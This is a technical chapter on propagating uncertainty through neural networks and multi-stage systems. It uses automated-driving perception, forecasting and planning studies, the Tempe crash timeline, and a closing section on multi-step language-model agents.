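To first order, the standard deviation of the output is the network's slope at the input multiplied by the standard deviation of the sensor noise. Neither factor depends on whether the training data contained anything like the input. Where the network is flat, the propagated standard deviation is therefore near zero, even for an input unlike any in the training data.

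The two-class network from the section on distant inputs has a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2x})$ for one class and training data between −2 and 2. Suppose x has a standard deviation of 0.1. At x = 0, in the middle of the training data, the propagated standard deviation of the probability is 5 percentage points. At x = 10, far outside the data, the probability curve is almost flat, and the propagated standard deviation is about 0.00000004 points. Using the logits instead doesn't help, because their slope, and therefore their propagated standard deviation, is the same at both points. Ji and colleagues saw the same flattening on real digits, where the output's spread was very small whenever the top score was near 100%.

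A network's output can also be flat around an input for other reasons. All the units that respond to an object may be off, or the features of an unfamiliar image may shrink until the biases determine the output, as Kang and colleagues found. A sharp daylight photograph of the horse-drawn carriage could therefore produce a confident "van" with almost no propagated variance. An ordinary car at the boundary between "car" and "van" can have a large propagated variance.

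Training with propagated noise can weakly link a network's output variance to how familiar the input is. When Petersen and colleagues trained this way, the loss pushed the variance down on the training images but not elsewhere. They tested such a digit classifier on a mixture of digits and handwritten letters, letting it decline the inputs it was least certain about. Their score measures the errors that remain across all rates of declining, and a perfect classifier would get 12.5%. The classifier scored 20.6% using the entropy of the softmax probabilities, 19.0% using propagated Gaussian noise and 18.3% using Cauchy noise. Cauchy noise therefore closed just over a quarter of the gap between softmax entropy and a perfect score.

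### Propagating trust instead of variance

A datasheet can't express that a sensor is dirty or that somebody has tampered with an image. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, propose to propagate ratings of trust alongside the ordinary computation. Each rating has three parts that add up to 1: trust, distrust and uncertainty. With r pieces of evidence in favour and s against, they are

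$$\frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

Eight pieces of evidence for a claim and none against it give a belief of 0.8, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.2. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1. The rules for combining these ratings come from subjective logic, an extension of probability theory that treats missing evidence separately from evidence against a claim.

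The method gives every input and weight a trust rating. A weight's rating rises during training when its gradients are small, meaning that the data no longer produce large corrections. At each unit, the method lowers the rating of each incoming value according to the rating of its weight, then averages the results. The final rating describes whether the answer rests on reliable evidence. Ouattara and colleagues stress that it isn't the probability that the answer is right.

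In their tests, propagation contributed little to detecting unfamiliar inputs. They rated each pixel by how well it matched the training images, then tested whether a network trained on digits could tell digits from pictures of clothing and clean digits from corrupted ones. They also ran the first test in reverse, with a network trained on clothing. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score | Clothing among digits | Corrupted digits | Digits among clothing |
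|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel ratings alone | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.481 |
| Pixel ratings after propagation | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.781 |
| Propagation with every pixel fully trusted | 0.896 | 0.639 | not tested |
| Softmax confidence | 0.883 | 0.631 | 0.805 |

Ouattara and colleagues acknowledge that the pixel ratings already detect unfamiliar images before the network processes them. The ratings fail in the reverse test because the pixel values found in digits are all common in pictures of clothing. The combined score still works in that test only because it includes the softmax confidence, and it performs slightly worse than that confidence alone.

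Propagation was more useful for exposing bad training data. In one experiment, the team added a patch to a third of the training images and swapped the labels of the patched 6s and 9s. The network still recognised clean 3s and clean 6s about equally well, at 98.0% and 97.6%, but their trust ratings were 0.884 and 0.503. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the team had told the system which patches and labels to distrust. In a second experiment, the system received no such information. With 10% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 94.7%, while trust fell from 0.998 to 0.682. Trust stayed at about 0.68 with 30% and 50% wrong labels, so it can show that some labels are wrong but not how many.

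These ratings can't replace a propagated variance. They ignore the size of the weights, so a pixel that the network multiplies by almost zero counts as much as one that decides the answer. They have no units, so a planner can't turn a trust of 0.7 into a margin in metres. For a single image, computing them took nearly 15 times as long as running the small network they accompanied. On the car, the pixel ratings alone might be a quick first check for a dirty lens, but the tests on traffic signs give little support even for that use. The same pixel shows different things from one road image to the next, and on the signs the ratings did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.545.

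## Passing uncertainty from one component of a system to the next

The car's planner receives only the outputs of earlier components, not the camera image, so a well-calibrated probability from the perception network affects the driving only if every component in between passes it on. McAllister and colleagues describe three layers of driving software. Perception identifies and locates what is around the car, prediction estimates where other road users will go, and the decision layer chooses how to steer and brake. In 2017 they proposed that each layer should both accept and output uncertainty. At the time, roboticists commonly built components with probabilistic outputs but had done much less work on probabilistic inputs.

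### Acting on a label or on a probability

In one example, an oncoming car is about to turn across an automated car's path at an intersection. The perception layer detects the oncoming car but does not detect its flashing indicator or that it is in the turning lane. If perception passes on only its most likely labels, the prediction layer receives no sign that the car may turn. If it passes on probabilities instead, the prediction layer can estimate how likely the oncoming car is to block the way, and the decision layer can brake.

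McAllister and colleagues give no figures, but hypothetical numbers can illustrate the stakes. Suppose perception gives a 40% probability that the oncoming car will turn, and half of such turns cross our path. The risk of a collision is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Suppose also that a collision has a loss of 1,000 units and braking a loss of 10, and that braking always prevents the collision.

| Output of perception | Estimated risk | Expected cost of driving on | Cost of braking | Action |
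|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not turning" | 0 | 0 | 10 | Drive on |
| 40% turning, 60% not turning | 0.2 | 200 | 10 | Brake |

Over 100 such encounters, the first system has about 20 collisions, at a cost of 20,000. The second brakes 100 times, at a cost of 1,000.

With these figures, braking is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 1%, or equivalently when the probability of a turn exceeds 2%. A hard label changes only at 50%, so it leads to the wrong action for every probability between 2% and 50%. An engineer could make perception report "turning" at 2% instead, but the right threshold changes from moment to moment. It is higher on a wet road with a lorry close behind, for example, because braking is more dangerous there. If perception passes on the probability, the decision layer can weigh the dangers of braking and not braking in the current situation.

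The probability passed on still has to be accurate. If an overconfident perception network assigned a turn a probability of only 1%, the estimated risk would be 0.5% and the second system would also drive on. The outputs passed between components therefore need calibration tests as much as the final output does.

### Choosing a format

The most direct way to pass on a distribution is to draw samples from it. Perception produces, say, 30 complete versions of the scene, and the prediction layer runs once on each. No component needs retraining, and because each sample is a whole scene, the samples preserve the links between objects. But the prediction layer has to run 30 times and, as with sampled weights, 30 samples will usually miss an outcome with a probability of 1%, the level of risk that mattered at the intersection. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that samples are of limited use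 in real-time systems, and they describe how to represent the perception system's epistemic uncertainty efficiently as an open problem.

Class probabilities are much more compact, with one number per label for each object. They don't indicate why a prediction is uncertain, so the unfamiliar carriage and the blurred shape at the kerb can produce identical outputs. They also omit any dependence between objects. If two shapes each have a 50% probability of being a pedestrian, the probabilities don't show whether the two are independent or exactly one of them is a pedestrian.

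The next component must accept a list of probabilities instead of a label and must be trained on lists that a real detector produced. A predictor trained on true labels has received only inputs such as (1, 0), so an input of (0.6, 0.4) is out of distribution. An engineer who can't retrain the predictor can run it once per label and weight the forecasts by the probabilities, as in the intersection calculation.

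The usual format for a position is a mean and a covariance matrix. A position with two coordinates takes five numbers: two means, two variances and one covariance. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) use this format to connect a tracker, which follows each pedestrian from frame to frame, to a network that forecasts where the pedestrian will walk. They replace the forecaster's first and last layers so that it accepts and returns five numbers per position instead of two, and then train it on noisy tracks. They also use the Jacobian rule from the previous section to convert each covariance matrix from pixels to metres on the ground, because one pixel covers more ground far from the camera than close to it.

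A single mean and covariance can't describe two separate possibilities. Suppose the tracker can't tell which of two detections, 4 metres apart, is the pedestrian it has been following. The two are equally likely, and each has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Da Silva Martins and colleagues would merge them with the formula for a deep ensemble, adding the detections' average variance to the variance of their means. The result is a Gaussian centred midway between the detections, with a variance of 0.25 + 4 = 4.25. It has the right overall spread, but it gives the highest probability to a place where the pedestrian almost certainly isn't.

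Passing on both candidates with their weights avoids this. The receiving component then has to handle a list of varying length, either by running once per hypothesis or by using an architecture designed for lists. But ten objects with three hypotheses each make 59,049 possible scenes, so the software has to discard unlikely ones, and one of those may involve a collision.

McAllister and colleagues suggest another way to combine uncertainties: mapping the probability that each patch of road is occupied. If an object has an 80% probability of existing, and 30% of its position distribution lies in our lane, it contributes 24% to the probability that the lane is occupied. They describe this as an untested idea that would be hard to compute in real time.

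Finally, a component can output a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a guaranteed probability, usually by conformal prediction. A perception layer might return "turning or going straight" as a 95% set. The set doesn't show how likely each answer is, so the planner has to guard against every answer or treat likely and unlikely ones alike. The next component must accept sets as input, for instance by forecasting the whole region that an object could reach.

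Guarantees also weaken along a chain. If two components each output a set that contains the truth 95% of the time, the guarantee that both are right is only 90%, because their failures might never coincide. To keep a 95% guarantee over ten components, each would need 99.5%. A planner that should act on a 1% risk can't rely on a set that omits the truth 5% of the time.

### Components that fail together

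A component that receives uncertainty in any format has to combine it with other information, and the usual shortcut is to treat the sources as independent. Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors that each miss 10% of pedestrians. Both miss the same pedestrian 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together, in which case the second detector catches no one the first one missed.

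This difference can change the decision. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody is stepping into the road, and both detectors report nothing. Ignoring false alarms, the probability falls by Bayes' rule to 0.25% if the detectors fail independently, but only to 2.4% if they always fail together. With the costs from the intersection example, the car should drive on in the first case and brake in the second.

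Most pairs of detectors fall between fully independent and fully shared failures, because they share some causes of failure. Suppose one frame in ten is recorded at dusk. Each detector misses 55% of pedestrians in those frames and 5% in the rest, or 10% overall. Even if the detectors are independent once the lighting is known, both miss the same pedestrian 3.25% of the time, more than three times the 1% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. At dusk, both miss the same pedestrian 30% of the time. An engineer can detect this dependence by counting joint misses on labelled data, separately for each condition. Two networks trained on the same images may also share failures unrelated to lighting or weather, such as errors on carriages if the training images contained few of them.

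Errors also persist over time. If a forecast's speed is off by 1 metre per second, its position is off by 5 metres after 5 seconds. A program that treats the speed error as a new, independent draw every half second would estimate a standard deviation of only 1.6 metres for the position error. *The Past Does Matter* (2022) points out that existing methods for models of motion make a similar assumption, because they treat the current state as independent of the uncertain model that produced it. It proposes a piecewise linear approximation of the model that avoids this assumption.

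### Forecasting from uncertain tracks

Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, tested whether a forecaster uses the uncertainty it receives. Many trackers already compute a covariance for each position, but forecasters had generally discarded it. The researchers gave the covariance to Trajectron++, an existing forecasting network, and report that this alone didn't change the uncertainty the network assigned to its forecasts, so they had to change the training loss as well.

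Their additional term measures the distance between the forecast distribution and a Gaussian that is centred on the true future position and has the tracker's covariance. A very narrow forecast is far from that Gaussian, so the term penalises overconfidence. They tested it on nuScenes, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, using tracks from a real laser-based detector and tracker. The table shows how often a vehicle's true position after 3 seconds fell within 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations of the forecast. These frequencies were calculated from the differences from the ideal that they reported.

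| Training loss | Within 1 | Within 2 | Within 3 | Average error of the mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal Gaussian in two dimensions | 39% | 86% | 99% | |
| Log-likelihood only (Trajectron++) | 4% | 15% | 21% | 3.66 m |
| Distance term only | 66% | 87% | 95% | 3.13 m |
| Both | 36% | 55% | 67% | 3.09 m |

The combined loss made the forecasts more accurate and much less overconfident, but a third of the vehicles still ended up outside a region that should have contained 99%. The distance term alone came closer to the ideal at 2 and 3 standard deviations. However, its distributions were too wide in the middle, and its NLL was 3.07, compared with 0.57 for the combined loss.

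Ivanovic and colleagues blame the overconfidence on the log-likelihood, which for any single example is best when the forecast is an infinitely narrow spike on the true position. This explanation is incomplete, because the network must forecast without the true position, and on average the log-likelihood is best when the variance matches the size of the errors. Overfitting is a likelier cause, though they didn't test this. Their remedy may also set the wrong target spread, because a tracker's covariance describes how precisely the tracker has estimated a position, which is different from how predictable a driver is 3 seconds ahead.

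The 2026 study by Da Silva Martins and colleagues shows how much the training data matter. They trained three pedestrian forecasters on clean, hand-labelled tracks and ran them on the output of a real tracker. They then trained the same networks on tracks with artificial errors, with additional targets from a second network that received clean tracks. The table gives results for video of a shopping street in Oxford. Coverage and area refer to the 95% regions.

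| Forecaster | Coverage, clean training | Area | Coverage, full method | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | 25.6% | 0.84 m² | 86.2% | 8.03 m² |
| MART | 83.3% | 10.8 m² | 97.5% | 8.79 m² |
| SingularTrajectory | 75.0% | 5.62 m² | 95.0% | 6.99 m² |

VISTA's coverage improved partly because its regions became nearly ten times as large. If the regions are circles, their radius grew from about 0.5 to 1.6 metres, enough to block most of a traffic lane. MART's result is more encouraging because its coverage rose while its regions shrank.

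All the versions in this comparison received the same kind of probabilistic input, so the improvement comes from the training, not the covariance. In a separate test on artificial noise, probabilistic inputs improved all three forecasters, but the test doesn't show how the networks used them. The covariance is crude. It depends on the size of the detection box divided by the detector's confidence, so its standard deviation is never smaller than about the width of the box. Da Silva Martins and colleagues say that it isn't a calibrated estimate.

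The type of artificial noise also mattered, because a tracker that is half a metre off in one frame is usually off in the same direction in the next. For VISTA, the average error of the best of 20 forecasts was 1.56 metres without added noise, 0.92 with independent noise and 0.64 with noise that persisted over time. For MART, independent and persistent noise gave almost equal errors of 0.60 and 0.58 metres.

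Cleaning up an input does not remove the need to pass on its uncertainty. When Da Silva Martins and colleagues smoothed the tracks with a Kalman filter, a standard method for removing noise, MART's forecasts became slightly more accurate, but its coverage fell from 83.3% to 75.1% as its prediction regions shrank to less than half their original size.

### Passing on an uncertain map

A car without a detailed map can estimate one from its cameras as it drives. Gu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction*, modified four networks that do this so that they also output an uncertainty for each point on a lane line, road boundary or crossing. The uncertainty was higher at greater distances from the car and where parked vehicles hid the road edge. The researchers then passed the uncertainty to two networks that forecast how vehicles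 will move over the next 3 seconds.

For HiVT, one of the two forecasters, every measure improved with every map. With one mapping network, the share of cases in which even the best of six forecasts ended more than 2 metres from the truth fell from 9.8% to 8.3%, a relative improvement of 15%. The average error of the best forecast fell by only 2% to 4%. Results for DenseTNT, the other forecaster, were mixed: its average error rose by 4% with one map, and its share of large misses rose from 15.2% to 15.9% with another, but it needed 22% to 50% fewer passes through the training data.

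Gu and colleagues also found that a much more accurate mapping network gave slightly worse forecasts than its predecessor. This supports McAllister and colleagues' argument that engineers should judge a component by its effect on the whole system. The same applies to uncertainty estimates. Gu and colleagues did not measure whether the map's stated uncertainties were calibrated, so better forecasts show that these uncertainties were informative, but not that a planner could read them as probabilities.

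The format of the uncertainties also affected the result. Gu and colleagues gave each point separate uncertainties in two directions, treated them as independent, and rotated each scene so that the car faced up the page. Suppose a point on a lane line has a standard deviation of 1 metre along the line and 0.1 metres across it. After a rotation of 45 degrees, their rule gives 0.71 metres in both directions. The format omits the correlation between the two directions, so it loses the information that the line's sideways position is accurate to 0.1 metres.

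Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction*, pass on the correlation as well. They found that adding map uncertainty by the earlier method helped when the car's motion was about to change, for instance on entering a bend. In the 52% of scenarios where the car's turning hardly changed between the past and the next 2 seconds, it raised the average error from 0.3466 to 0.3490 metres. Their method therefore makes one forecast with map uncertainty and one without, and combines them using weights from a small network. They report improvements of up to 23.6%.

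A loss of 2 millimetres in steady driving is by itself little reason to make a second forecast. The benefit appears when past motion is a poor guide and the forecaster has to rely on the map, which is the more useful finding. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) adds uncertainty about the type of map element to uncertainty about its position. With both included, forecasts that had left the road stay on it in the scenes the paper illustrates, but selected scenes are weak evidence of a general improvement.

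These driving studies evaluate only forecasts, so they don't show whether a planner that received the wider or better-shaped distributions would have fewer collisions, or how often it would brake.

### How changing labels affected a forecast in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report describes how the software labelled her and predicted her path.

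| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the test vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
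| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and its label, which suggested a typical goal. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The NTSB concludes that the system couldn't predict the pedestrian's path correctly because it never classified her as a pedestrian and discarded the tracking history of objects whose labels changed. It adds that the design didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

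The NTSB doesn't describe this as a failure to pass on uncertainty, and its timeline lists labels but not their probabilities. The NTSB also reports that the operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show and looked down for about 5 of the last 6 seconds.

Still, the timeline illustrates how a hard label can keep uncertainty from reaching the next component. The sensors had located an object in the road for more than 5 seconds, and the sequence of positions contained most of what the software needed, whatever the object was. Suppose each position has an error of 0.1 metres. Two readings a tenth of a second apart give a speed with a standard deviation of 1.4 metres per second, which is about walking speed. Two readings a full second apart reduce this to 0.14. After each reset, the speed was uncertain, but treating the object as stationary amounted to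 a precise forecast. A distribution over speeds would have spread the object's possible positions across several metres of road within 2 seconds.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman who was hit as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided the collision. The simulation tested the new version of the software as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of keeping earlier positions.

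### Would a cautious car brake too often?

The Tempe vehicle's design also shows that developers take false alarms seriously. When its software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for 1 second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take control. According to the NTSB, Uber added the delay because it feared the car would make extreme manoeuvres for hazards that didn't exist. In Tempe, the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, and the vehicle travelled about 19 metres during it.

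A planner that receives full distributions will brake for many events that don't happen. Suppose it meets 1,000 oncoming cars, each with a 3% probability of turning and therefore a 1.5% risk of collision, and that the penalty is 1,000 units for a collision and 10 for braking. Driving on every time would cause about 15 collisions, for a total penalty of 15,000, while braking every time would total 10,000. Braking is therefore the right policy, although about 985 of the 1,000 stops would be unnecessary. Passengers would reasonably complain, and other drivers might run into the back of the car, so the engineer should include these effects in the penalty for braking. If that penalty were 50 units instead of 10, the car would brake only when the risk of collision exceeded 5%.

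The objection is stronger when the probabilities are too high. If the true risk is 0.5%, driving on has an expected cost of 5,000, and the cautious policy costs 5,000 more than that. Probabilities can end up too high when every component adds its own safety margin. If three components each double the standard deviation, the result is eight times too large. It is better for each component to pass on its best estimate and for the decision layer to apply caution once, through the costs.

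Braking and driving on are rarely the only choices. McAllister and colleagues point out that a planner can also act to reduce its uncertainty, for instance by moving to get a better view. At the original intersection, where the risk was 20%, suppose the car can ease off slightly for a penalty of 1 and watch for half a second, after which it is clear whether the other car will cross its path. If the other car will cross, braking harder adds a penalty of 15. The expected penalty is therefore 1 + 0.2 × 15 = 4, compared with 10 for braking at once. A planner that receives only the hard label "not turning" has no reason to ease off and watch, because the label leaves out the 20% risk.

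Long forecasts cause a different kind of excessive caution. McAllister and colleagues warn that the possible positions of other road users 3 to 10 seconds ahead can cover the entire road. This spread arises partly because the prediction layer ignores how people respond to the car. A driver in the next lane may make room for a car that signals and begins to merge, but a forecast that ignores the car's actions may never include a gap. The researchers recommend predicting other road users' movements and choosing the car's actions jointly. They also note that a planner that minimised only the probability of collision would never move.

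Uber removed the 1-second delay after the crash and told the NTSB that the number of false emergencies hadn't risen. But it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a 1-mile loop, so this is limited evidence about faster roads.

### Training the whole system at once

To avoid the awkwardness of passing distributions between components, an engineer might train one network from the camera to the brakes. McAllister and colleagues see an advantage in this. Training a perception network alone may emphasize outlining clouds as much as finding the vehicle ahead, whereas joint training optimizes it for driving. The layers can also exchange long lists of learned numbers instead of labels or Gaussians.

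But training doesn't guarantee that those numbers include the uncertainty. Careful drivers have few near-collisions, so a network trained to imitate them may rarely be penalised for discarding a 2% possibility. Joint training also needs a lot of data. Ivanovic and colleagues object that the uncertainty is implicit, which makes it difficult for engineers to analyse or to probe with "what if" questions. With separate components, a tester can directly check whether perception's turning probabilities are well calibrated.

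As a compromise, McAllister and colleagues propose training the components separately, then fine-tuning them together while still training each on its own task. Each layer still produces a readable output. However, fine-tuning for the final action can damage the calibration of the intermediate outputs. At the intersection, the car brakes for any turning probability above 2%, so training on the final action alone would not correct a perception network that outputs 90% when it should output 40%. The calibration tests therefore need repeating after joint training. This compromise seems the better choice for the car, because the components can adapt to each other and their uncertainty can still be checked.

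### Chains of language-model steps

A language-model agent carries out a task in several steps, such as finding an invoice, reading the account number and making a payment. Each step usually passes plain text to the next, and this text works like a hard label. If the model gave two account numbers similar probabilities, the text contains only one of them.

Suppose each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and any error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time. If all the errors occur on the same difficult tasks, it succeeds 95% of the time. Shared causes of error therefore make such a chain more reliable, but they weaken a pair of detectors meant to back each other up. They also make it risky to let a model check its own work, because the misunderstanding that caused an error can also make the check miss it.

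The agent can use formats similar to those described for the car. It can run the whole chain several times and compare the results, which multiplies the computation. It can also carry two candidate account numbers forward with their probabilities, but the next step has to use those probabilities correctly, and a model trained mostly on ordinary text may not do so. Unlike the car, the agent can often stop and ask, and *Position*, the 2025 paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, recommends follow-up questions for this reason. If a wrong payment costs 1,000 and a question costs 10, the agent should ask whenever the probability of an error exceeds 1%. It can apply that rule only if the uncertainty about the account number is passed to the payment step.
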